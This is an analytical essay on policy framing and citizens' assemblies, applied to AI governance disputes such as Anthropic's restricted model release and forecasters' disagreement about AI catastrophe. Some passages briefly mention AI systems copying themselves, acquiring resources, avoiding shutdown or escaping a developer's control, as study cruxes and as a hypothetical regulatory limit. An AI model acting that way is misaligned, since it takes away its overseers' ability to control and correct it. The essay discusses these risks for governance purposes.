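Majone's advice to adapt an argument to its audience could reward whoever writes best. Both sides in the Mythos dispute had striking numbers. Anthropic could cite 10,000 serious flaws found, and VulnCheck could cite 217 fixed out of 37,966. Both numbers become somewhat less striking if the reader asks Toulmin's question, which claim the data are supposed to support. VulnCheck's figure is decent evidence that open-source repairs lag far behind discoveries, but almost no evidence that Anthropic's partners failed to repair their own products. A reader who never asks the question will probably remember the more dramatic figure. Hoppe reports a related complaint that analysts who set out to expose official arguments end up supplying "rhetorical ammunition" and deepening the quarrel.

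A tidy structure can itself be persuasive. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open. Nobody with the will and the authority to find fault had examined the argument properly, so its form did not help.

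The best protection is therefore a capable opponent who can see the evidence. VulnCheck and Epoch AI partly filled this role for Mythos Preview, but they had only public data, so no assessment covers the partners' unpublished repairs. The government's order was even harder to examine. According to Anthropic, the letter imposing it gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders had a claim but no data or warrant to test.

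## Analysing the frames behind a dispute

Breaking an argument into parts shows which general rule each side relies on, but not why a rule that seems obvious to one side seems absurd to the other. In *Frame Reflection* (1994), Donald Schön and Martin Rein looked for the explanation in frames, the "underlying structures of belief, perception, and appreciation" on which policy positions rest. A frame is a party's story about what the problem is, which facts matter and what should be done.

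Schön had earlier given the example of American cities in the 1950s, where planners described poor neighbourhoods as "blighted". Blight is a disease, and the sensible response to a disease is to cut it out before it spreads, so cities demolished whole districts. Critics described similar neighbourhoods as natural communities, and wanted cities to repair the buildings and let the residents stay. Both descriptions could be supported with facts, such as bad plumbing for the planners and neighbours who relied on one another for the critics. In a 1979 paper, quoted in UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an archived encyclopedia entry, Schön concluded that the hardest part of social policy is "problem setting", or deciding what the problem is, rather than finding the best solution to it. He and Rein called the step from describing a situation to prescribing a remedy the "normative leap",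 which people rarely notice because the description makes the remedy look natural.

### Disagreements and controversies

Evidence can settle a policy disagreement but not a policy controversy, in which the parties hold conflicting frames and so differ about which facts are relevant and what those facts mean. The conflicting counts of repaired software flaws in Anthropic's programme were a disagreement, since a complete ledger would show which count was right. The question of whether a private company should choose who gets a dangerous model first is closer to a controversy.

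Negotiation may not end a controversy either. *Using Disagreements for Superordinate Frame Configuration* summarises Schön's view that a compromise is unlikely to hold once people have to carry it out. Officials who still hold different frames will read the same clause differently.

Schön and Rein also distinguished rhetorical frames, which people use to persuade others, from action frames, which guide what people do. An analyst finds rhetorical frames in speeches and manifestos, and infers action frames from laws, budgets and routines. The two can differ within one organisation. The Home Office said its face recognition test would help police to reduce bias, but the police chiefs gave up a less biased setting to get more leads. Their conduct is better evidence of their action frame than the test's stated purpose is.

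### Frame reflection, step by step

In frame reflection, the parties to a policy dispute examine their own frames together in order to redesign the policy. Schön and Rein thought this worked best among people who have to make a particular programme work, because they find out when an idea fails, while people who only debate the policy may never find out.

Each party first works out how it understands the problem, looking at its own conduct as well as its statements. It then tries to see the situation from the other party's position and asks how its own actions may have helped cause the trouble. Next, the parties redesign part of the policy and put it into practice. They watch how other people respond, which Schön called the situation's "back talk", and revise the design and sometimes the frame. Rein later described the process in *Primary and secondary reframing* as open, deliberative, and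 grounded in argument and evidence. He and Schön thought people had to examine their frames before facts could help much in a controversy.

### Homelessness in Massachusetts

One of the three cases in *Frame Reflection* is the response to homelessness in Massachusetts in the 1980s. Michael Dukakis returned as governor in January 1983 and made the problem a priority. Housing advocates blamed a shortage of cheap homes, some people blamed the state for closing mental hospitals without providing enough care outside them, and still others blamed the habits of the homeless themselves. Each explanation had its own remedy: subsidised housing, social services, or stricter conditions on aid.

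The legislature passed a law in 1983 that obliged the state to shelter homeless families. When the shelters filled up, welfare officials put families in motels, which were expensive and bad places to raise children. Rent subsidies were the obvious alternative, but housing officials had to share a limited number among everyone waiting, and they had reason to fear that poor families would enter shelters to move up the queue. Welfare officials framed the problem as an emergency in which they had to find a family a bed that night, while housing officials framed it as a shortage in which a home for one family meant no home for another. More data on the number of families in motels would not have settled whose claim came first.

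The officials never agreed on what caused homelessness. Their policy drew on several explanations at once, with shelters for emergencies, rent subsidies to get families out of them, and social services for those who needed more than a home. Money became scarce when the state's economy slumped at the end of the decade, but the obligation to shelter families survived. Boston still has a serious homelessness problem, but according to *Homelessness in Greater Boston since 1980*, the more than one hundred shelters built in the state reinforced the work of churches and charities, and the city is still the only state capital where families have a legally binding right to shelter.

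Schön and Rein offered their cases as evidence that people who design and run programmes can sometimes resolve disputes that look insoluble in debate. The Massachusetts case supports this only up to a point. The officials all worked for one governor, who could insist that they cooperate, and during the boom years the state could afford to fund several remedies without choosing between them. It is also hard to tell from the result whether the officials reflected on their frames, and so changed what they wanted, or bargained their way to a compromise between what they already wanted. The best sign of reflection would be a housing official who came to favour subsidies for motel families even when free to refuse them.

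Rein also described "secondary reframing", in which officials move an activity from one policy field into another and the new field's goals take over. Homelessness, for example, became partly a matter for housing officials. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US government responded to a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards by barring foreign nationals from the model. This replaced a question about how well the safeguards worked with one about the users' nationality, although nobody had argued that the second was a good substitute for the first.

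### What a frame is not

An interest is what a party stands to gain or lose. Police forces had an interest in keeping the lower face-matching threshold because it gave them more leads. But a party needs some account of the situation to tell what would benefit it, and extra leads are a benefit only to someone who sees unsolved crime as the main problem. One rough test is to imagine that the benefit disappears, since a party that held its position only out of interest would then drop it.

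A frame influences which question a person asks, and an opinion is the person's answer. Two people with different frames may both oppose the release of an AI model, one because it might escape human control and the other because the company exploited the workers who prepared its training data. Better safety tests would satisfy only the first person.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard that the person accepts. Psychologists use "framing" for one such bias, which causes confusion. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described by the number of people saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described by the number who would die, only 22% preferred the certain outcome.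 The two descriptions are equivalent, so anyone who sees this has a reason to correct the choice. "Blight" and "community" are not equivalent, because they draw attention to different facts, and a planner can use either word without making a logical error.

Carol Bacchi, an Australian political theorist, developed a related method built on the question "what's the problem represented to be?" (WPR). The analyst starts from a proposal and works backwards. If a government offers training courses to women to get more of them into positions of influence, it represents the problem as women's lack of training and leaves out the employers' conduct. Bacchi distinguishes WPR from frame analysis in *Governing AI*. Frame analysts usually examine how people talk about a problem that they assume exists. Bacchi holds that problems do not exist apart from the ways proposals represent them, and she asks how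 a way of thinking became possible, not why somebody adopted it. She also expects researchers to ask the same questions of their own proposals.

Her method suits cases in which nobody is arguing, such as the EU's AI Act. Using it, Pham and Davies found that the Act presents AI as both an opportunity and a threat, and they went on to ask whether the rights it protects extend to migrants. Applied to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, the method would identify a different omission. A company that responds to a dangerous ability by choosing who can use the model represents the problem as misuse by outsiders and leaves out its own decision to build the model.

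The drawback of WPR is that Bacchi distrusts the category of evidence, which she associates with positivism. An analyst using WPR could show that Massachusetts treated homelessness as a lack of rooms, but could not easily say whether the subsidies worked. Bacchi could answer that "worked" depends on who counts as homeless. This is true, but the definition has little effect on whether a given family has a bed tonight.

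### Three narratives about AI

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three accounts of AI risk, using one manifesto for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, published *The Problem* in 2025. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms to marginalised people, published its research philosophy in 2022. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text's vision of the future, view of society, view of science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. The last column of this table, on standards of evidence, is an inference from the arguments they describe, because standards of evidence were not among their four headings.

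| Narrative | The problem | The remedy | Evidence likely to carry weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (MIRI) | AI systems smarter than people will pursue goals that conflict with human survival | An international "off switch" to halt development | Reasoning about what goal-directed systems would do, and the companies' incentives to build them |
| Accelerationism (Andreessen) | Fear and regulation hold back growth | Free markets and more technology | The historical record of growth and rising living standards |
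| Critical AI scholarship (DAIR) | AI entrenches existing inequality | Community control, including the right not to build | The experience of affected people, who take part in the research and get paid for it |

Readers can accept the same finding and use it to support any of the three frames. When the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack, a reader who shared MIRI's frame could take the result as a warning about the next model. One who agreed with Andreessen could see a tool that would repair the world's software if regulators did not interfere. One who agreed with DAIR might ask why unpaid volunteers had to deal with the flaws the model found.

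Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three narratives are deterministic, meaning that each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. This seems unfair to DAIR, whose members insist that communities can reshape or refuse AI. A warning that inequality will grow unless somebody acts is a conditional prediction, and so is MIRI's forecast of extinction. These predictions are no more deterministic than a doctor's warning that an infection will spread without antibiotics. The better criticism is that each narrative considers too narrow a range of remedies, since none leaves much room for the others' concerns.

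Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend a pragmatic approach that judges policies by observable results and adjusts them as evidence comes in. That is sensible for biased hiring software, but MIRI would object that nobody could learn from an extinction afterwards, so preferring observable harms is already a position in the dispute. Oldenburg and Papyshev also call their work a snapshot. They chose the three groups in advance, used one text for each, and do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

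Manifestos show rhetorical frames, and a government's action frame may combine several. Oldenburg and Papyshev think the UK institute does this, because it studies loss of control alongside misuse and bias. In the United States, they trace a change between two presidential orders. The Biden administration's 2023 order singled out models by the computing power used to train them, which fits a concern with dangerous capabilities. The Trump administration's 2025 order presents AI as a race for global leadership and regulation as a hindrance.

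### An experiment in persuasion

If frames determine which facts matter, then better arguments and more information should do little to bring opposing sides together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a claim close to this through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

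They recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on general questions, and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy.

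Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned specialists. Members of the two groups met in pairs every two weeks, summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 into quick forecasting questions and had participants study four in depth.

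| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that over 60% of people die because of AI before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of a severe bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
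| Year by which AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap at the end was still more than a hundredfold, and misunderstanding does not seem to explain it, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant respect, how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond, rather than about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others.

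The best of the shared cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. To show how much the more informative questions could matter to one person, they describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of some warning event at 20%. The sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.37% if the event happened, still far below a 20% risk, and lower it to 0.41% if it did not. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to the original 1% (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41), as they must for anyone whose forecasts are consistent.

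Bayes' rule explains part of this resistance without reference to frames. A consistent forecaster who starts at 0.12% should move to 20% only after seeing evidence about 200 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Few events before 2030 could be that informative. Frames are more useful for explaining the initial 0.12%, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it.

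The experiment also tested arguments more than facts, because participants learned few new facts in eight weeks. The largest came from outside the experiment, where GPT-4 had just appeared and governments had begun to take notice. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the policy response as their reason. The group was small, and the organisers had picked people for their disagreement, so the study is weak evidence of how undecided people respond. In a broader survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% called the matter complicated (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, 2025). These are self-reports, but they suggest that small changes of belief are normal.

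The sceptics said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. Their standard of evidence is therefore a frame in Schön and Rein's sense, but one that specifies which facts could change it.

### A change of mind after the mathematics results

Facts of that kind emerged in 2026, though they concerned what AI can do more than whether it is dangerous. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, had called himself moderately bearish about AI progress in the short term and explosively bullish in the long term. He had argued that if AI were close to learning as people do, companies would not need to train it skill by skill on tasks with checkable answers.

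Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel also cited METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its own use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

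Patel did more than extend a trend. He accepted the objection that AI has been much better at proving theorems than at asking deep questions, but thought it mattered less in AI research, where companies want methods that measurably work and care little about theory. A year earlier, he had treated the companies' reliance on checkable tasks as a sign that AI was far from human-like learning. New facts had since changed his interpretation, and success on checkable tasks was now his main reason for expecting a rapid advance.

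This counts against the strong claim that facts cannot change frames, but it is one case, and it is reported here because he changed his mind. Others read the same results differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions to METR's report and found many people with shorter forecasts and many who remained sceptical. Patel himself (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, addresses the objection that choosing a good measure of progress is most of the work, so AI that excels at improving a given measure has skipped the hard part. He replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar game. This dispute looks like a disagreement in Schön and Rein's sense, because a few years of results should show who is right.

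Patel's original frame had also made the change easier. He already believed that superintelligence was coming and would matter enormously, and the mathematics changed only when he expected it. In the terms of the 2023 experiment, the results bear on how soon AI will surpass people, but hardly at all on what goals it will have or how society will respond. They also showed that both sides' forecasts had been too late. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the median superforecaster had expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the median expert had expected it in 2030, five years after it happened.

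People can also agree on what to do when their estimates differ. On 27 November 2026, Patel hosted a debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Both meant an explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert. They agreed that either figure warranted a serious plan, and that the United States, if it might need a treaty, should stop antagonising China. One of the sceptics in the 2023 experiment had similarly said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

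The rule for weighing errors shows why. At the worried group's estimate of 20%, a precaution that would prevent the catastrophe is worth taking if the catastrophe would be more than 4 times as bad as a needless precaution. At the sceptics' 0.12%, it would have to be about 830 times as bad. The two groups should therefore disagree only about precautions for which this ratio is between 4 and 830. If extinction is thousands of times worse than needlessly testing models before release, both groups should want the tests. Needlessly halting AI development would be far worse than needless testing, so the gap between the estimates could decide whether the groups agree on a halt.

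### Can a frame explain any view?

Critics have long complained that "frame" is too elastic. In *Approaches to policy framing*, Dodge and Metze (2024) reviewed 68 articles and found five different approaches. The sociologist Robert Benford (1997), a leading scholar of how social movements frame their causes, called for systematic empirical studies. The complaint is serious because an analyst can describe a frame after the fact to fit whatever someone says. If Andreessen cites economic growth, the analyst can attribute this to his frame, and if he had cited inequality, the analyst could have described a different one.

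The remedy is to attribute frames in a way that could prove wrong. Before looking, the analyst should say which facts a party will cite, which proposals it will reject and what evidence would change its mind. Participants in the 2023 experiment said what evidence would change their minds when they gave conditional forecasts, so anyone can check whether the sceptics change their forecasts if a dangerous ability appears. If they do not, an analyst who took their stated standard of evidence at face value was wrong.

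Identifying the frame behind a view also doesn't show whether the view is true. MIRI's narrative has a history and an audience, and so does the germ theory of disease. An analyst who treats "that is just your frame" as a rebuttal invites the accusation that post-positivists have helped to bring about post-truth politics. Schön and Rein wanted people to examine their own frames first, which makes frame analysis much less useful for attacking opponents.

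### Why would the powerful reflect?

A party that can impose its policy has little reason to examine its frame. Merlijn van Hulst and Dvora Yanow argue in *From policy frames to framing* (2016) that Schön and Rein's approach needs more attention to politics and to how framing is tied to people's identities. A security official who admits that the problem might not be a security problem may feel that their job is at stake.

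Formal consultation does not remove the difficulty. Powell and McKelvey took part in AI consultations in the United Kingdom and Canada, and report in *AI policymaking as drama* (2024) that these opened some opportunities for researchers but that talk of inevitability and hype came to dominate. If the organisers assume that AI is coming regardless, participants can discuss how to adapt but will struggle to ask whether to build it.

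Schön and Rein's approach works best where the parties need one another to act. The welfare officials in Massachusetts could not empty the motels without rent subsidies, and the housing officials could not ignore families that the state had to shelter by law. The police chiefs did not need anyone's consent to lower the face-matching threshold, and they lowered it without telling the data protection regulator. If the law had required the regulator's agreement, they would have had to explain why the extra leads justified more wrong matches, and to hear the regulator's reply.

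AI companies are somewhere in between. Anthropic could choose its partners alone, but it needed volunteers to repair the flaws, so it had some reason to listen when they objected. People a company does not need, such as the patients of a small hospital that gets no early access, lack that influence. Legislators could give them some by requiring developers to answer objections publicly before release. They could also put the question to citizens' assemblies, whose members have no product to defend and so have less to lose by changing the frame.

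## Combining expert analysis with public deliberation

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Such a group could have said how many extra leads would justify one more wrong match, a question on which the laboratory had no special knowledge, though it could not have measured how often the police software picked out the wrong face. Scholars of risk have proposed several ways of deciding which questions should go to experts, to the public, or to both.

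### Stirling's four conditions

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, thinks advisers mislead governments when they reduce everything they do not know to probabilities. His scheme sorts incomplete knowledge by how well people know the likelihood of each outcome, and how well they know, and agree on, the outcomes themselves. The examples here apply it to AI and aviation.

| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
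|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods well founded | Risk: engine failure in airliners | Ambiguity: wrong matches by police face recognition |
| Likelihoods poorly founded | Uncertainty: ransomware attacks using next year's AI | Ignorance: harms from AI that nobody has thought of |

Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, accepts calculation for problems such as airline safety and familiar diseases. For other problems, he wants advisers to present several reasonable interpretations, each with its assumptions. He cites 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave narrow ranges or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude, so a minister could have used them to defend almost any ranking of the technologies. Some of that variation probably reflects real differences between power plants, which a closer comparison could account for. But a minister who saw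 only one of the studies would not have known how widely the results varied.

Under uncertainty, an adviser can use a decision rule that needs no probabilities, such as minimising the worst regret. In the earlier safeguard example, a regulator who acts needlessly loses *C*, and one who fails to act when the danger is real loses *L*. The worst regret is therefore *C* for acting and *L* for waiting, so the rule is to act whenever *L* exceeds *C*. The regulator who put *L* at 20 times *C* waited when the experts estimated a 2% chance that the danger was real, but would act if they withdrew that estimate as baseless. The rule would also require safeguards against nearly impossible dangers, so a regulator needs good grounds for discarding the probability.

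Stirling uses multicriteria mapping for ambiguity. Each participant chooses criteria, weights them and scores the options against them, and the analyst shows how the rankings depend on those choices. In 1999 he and his colleagues mapped the views of leading British science advisers on genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use" in policymaking, but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. This is one minister's reaction, reported by a designer of the study, but it suggests that officials may underestimate how much complexity politicians can handle.

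Analysts facing ignorance need to ask a different kind of question, such as how easily a government could reverse a decision that turned out badly. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies.

### Who should take part

Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, argues that who should discuss a risk depends on the type of problem. Agency staff can handle a simple risk by applying existing rules. If the causes are complicated, experts from several fields need to compare their evidence, for instance in a Delphi study. When large uncertainties remain, Renn would also include the groups that stand to gain or lose, because they have to agree how much extra safety is worth paying for. He would include the wider public when people disagree about what the facts mean or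 what deserves protection.

More science does not move a problem back down this scale when people disagree about values. Renn's example is passive smoking. Its causes are fairly simple and the evidence is good, but people still dispute how far to restrict smokers. The police software was a similar case once the laboratory had reported its results, but the police chiefs treated the threshold as a routine matter for staff.

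The scheme's weakness is that someone has to classify the problem first, and an official who calls a dispute "complex" keeps it among experts. To address this, Renn proposes an early stage in which regulators, experts and organised groups frame the problem together and ask whether it is about risk at all. This helps people who already belong to an organisation, but people wrongly matched by face recognition software usually don't have one, and many never learn of the error.

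### Post-normal science

Renn's scheme deals with one difficulty at a time, but some problems combine them all. In 1993 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz used the term post-normal science for the work required when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". Normal science, in Thomas Kuhn's sense, is puzzle-solving within a theory that everyone in the field accepts, and in normal policymaking officials act on what specialists tell them. Neither works well for a nuclear accident, where the probability is close to zero and the possible loss is close to unlimited, so a small error in the probability changes the expected loss enormously.

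Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed that in post-normal science an "extended peer community" should judge whether the evidence is good enough for the decision. It includes people with practical knowledge and people who would bear the consequences, as well as the specialists who review ordinary scientific papers. The open-source maintainers who checked Anthropic's reports of software flaws in effect played this role. They know their own software, and they often rated a flaw less serious than the model had. It is harder to see what a randomly chosen citizen could add to a debate over whether a benchmark predicts real attacks, but such a person has a much better claim to help decide how strong the evidence must be before a company releases a model.

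Amodio (2025), in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, uses these ideas to criticise the EU's AI Act. European environmental law contains a precautionary principle, under which uncertainty can be a reason to act. The AI Act's drafters recognised that AI is changeable and unpredictable, but they relied on risk categories, conformity assessments and industry-led standards, all of which assume that assessors can know and control the risks. Amodio fears that companies' priorities will become technical requirements that look objective, and prefers the participatory assessments that UNESCO has developed. The criticism applies better to the standards than to the whole Act, which leaves some room for surprises. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses, and providers must monitor those systems after selling them.

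### Analysis and deliberation in rounds

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, sets out a procedure for bringing experts and affected people together. American agencies usually treated "risk characterization" as the last step, in which they summarised a finished analysis for the decision-maker and then informed the public. The committee considered this a misconception, because analysts make contestable judgments much earlier, when they formulate the problem, choose which options and outcomes to study, and gather and combine the information.

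In the committee's analytic-deliberative process, experts and affected people discuss each of these steps, and either group's contribution can lead the other to return to an earlier step. SaferAI's ransomware model, which measured damage in dollars, could have gone through such a process. Nurses and patients might first say that they care more about cancelled operations than about ransoms. The analysts would then collect records of cancellations and add them to the model. If the analysts then reported that a proposed safeguard would prevent many ransoms but few cancellations, the group could look for a better one, which nobody would have had a reason to do if the public had seen only the final dollar figure.

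The committee conceded that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated and that nobody had clearly defined success for the parts of the process. The case for the procedure in 1996 therefore rested more on argument than on measured results. The committee also took concerns about cost and practicality seriously, and advised agencies to diagnose each decision first so that they could match the process to it. For example, holding a full round of public meetings on every software update would waste participants' time.

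### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people or addresses. Usually only a small share accept, often 5% to 10% in comparable German exercises. The organisers then hold a second lottery among those who accepted, with quotas so that the final group, often around 100 people, matches the population in age, sex, region and education. They normally pay members, which helps people on low incomes to attend. People who accept may still be more interested in politics or more trusting of government than their neighbours, so some organisers also set quotas for members' initial opinions on the topic.

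In the learning phase that follows, an advisory group, which should include people from opposing sides, chooses witnesses. Assembly members question the witnesses and can ask for others. They then work in small groups, where facilitators stop anyone from dominating. They draft recommendations with reasons, amend them together and vote, usually in secret. The authority that commissioned the assembly receives the recommendations and vote counts, and should reply in public.

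Narrow votes deserve some suspicion. If 55% of the whole population would support a proposal after hearing the same evidence, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 would still produce a majority against it about 13% of the time. With 65% support, this would happen well under 1% of the time. The true chance of error is probably higher, since members persuade one another and may all move in the same direction. Organisers can require a larger majority or, as with German "planning cells", put the same programme to many separate panels of about 25 people. If most panels reach similar conclusions, the result is unlikely to be due to chance or one persuasive member.

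Other procedures that consult people or pool their judgments answer different questions:

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A random sample | Answer questions at once | The share of people holding each opinion |
| Public consultation | Whoever responds | Send in comments | A collection of arguments, many from organised interests |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample | Answer questions, hear evidence, discuss it, then answer again | Individual opinions before and after |
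| Expert Delphi study | Invited specialists | Estimate, read the others' reasons, then revise | Probabilities or quantities |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot to mirror the population | Hear evidence, discuss it and draft proposals | Joint recommendations with reasons and votes |

Polls are cheap and can reach far more people than an assembly. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites one in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The figure shows widespread concern, but not how long a pause people want or what they would give up for it. Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, adds that opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind them are steadier. Nelson therefore recommends methods that give people time to learn, talk to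 others and work out their reasons.

### A division of labour for AI

In a forum essay of August 2026, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue separates four jobs that people tend to lump together as "AI governance". Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuing it, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires specialists, speed and sometimes information too dangerous to share. Officials have to choose the response to an emergency, though an assembly can set limits in advance on what they may do. Afterwards, an assembly can review whether companies and officials acted properly.

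This division would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards had to be to justify a response. An assembly could have proposed a standard months earlier, along with limits on the response, including whether officials may exclude users by nationality. Engineers would still have had to work out what the bypass let people do.

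The jobs overlap more than the essay implies. If an assembly lets officials suspend a model after a "serious" bypass, someone still has to decide whether a bypass that works for only a few kinds of request is serious. Specialists will make some of these value choices while they diagnose an incident. The later review is the main check on those choices, so reviewers would need an account of them. If the details were secret, reviewers would also need investigators with access who could report what mattered.

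### Setting a limit on loss of control

Suppose a legislature wants to limit the risk that a developer loses control of a model. All the figures here are invented.

1. The legislature commissions an assembly to define the harm and say how much risk of it is acceptable. It promises a public reply and keeps the power to refuse.
2. Engineers explain what could go wrong. The members decide that a company must report any copy of a model that gets out and is shut down within hours. They reserve the limit for a copy that runs on outside computers and that nobody can shut down.
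3. Two groups of experts estimate the chance that releasing a new model without another three months of tests would lead to this harm. One group puts it at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100. They publish both figures and explain that they disagree about whether the model will behave in use as it did in tests.
4. The members conclude that such a loss of control would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay of three months. By the rule *C*/(*C* + *L*), the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.
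5. One estimate falls below the limit and the other above it. The members cannot tell which experts are right, but they can say who should bear the doubt. They vote that the developer must wait until it has answered the higher estimate with new evidence.
6. The legislature enacts the limit. A technical agency turns it into tests, for instance of whether the model can copy itself to another machine, and engineers run them.
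7. If a model escapes anyway, officials respond at once within the powers the legislature has given them. A new assembly later reads the investigators' report and judges whether the company and the officials kept to the rules.

The members' ratio decides the case only if it is below 99 to 1, where even the pessimistic experts' estimate would permit release, or above 9,999 to 1, where even the optimistic estimate would require delay. Between those values, the outcome depends on which estimate is right, which the assembly cannot resolve, so the fifth step matters most.

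Organisers would have to take care over the fourth step, because few people have a feeling for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and Tversky and Kahneman's experiment showed how much the wording of a choice can matter. They could put the question in several equivalent forms and show members any inconsistency in their answers. They could also show members the risk limits that regulators set for nuclear plants and aircraft.

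### A global assembly on the pace of AI

A national limit does little about a developer in another country. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Reema Patel and Rich Wilson, 2025) proposes such an assembly as one answer. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists looser designs that others have suggested. In one, partners in many places hold local dialogues on a common plan. In another, an expert body pays existing assemblies to take up AI questions.

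The case became more pressing in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, argue that agreement among chief executives cannot stop the race. Companies race one another, as do the United States and China, and American companies cite the race with China as the reason not to regulate their own.

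Landemore and Tang compare the race between AI developers to Rousseau's stag hunt and deny that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Rousseau's story, a party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will take the hare. The payoffs below, for one developer, are invented to fit the story.

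| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival slows down. Slowing down yields 4*q* on average, and racing yields 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so slowing down is better if *q* is above two thirds. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will slow down therefore races, even though both would prefer that neither did. Players in such a game need assurance rather than force, and according to Landemore and Tang, assurance takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The companies have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but they engage these evaluators themselves and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of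 companies and governments.

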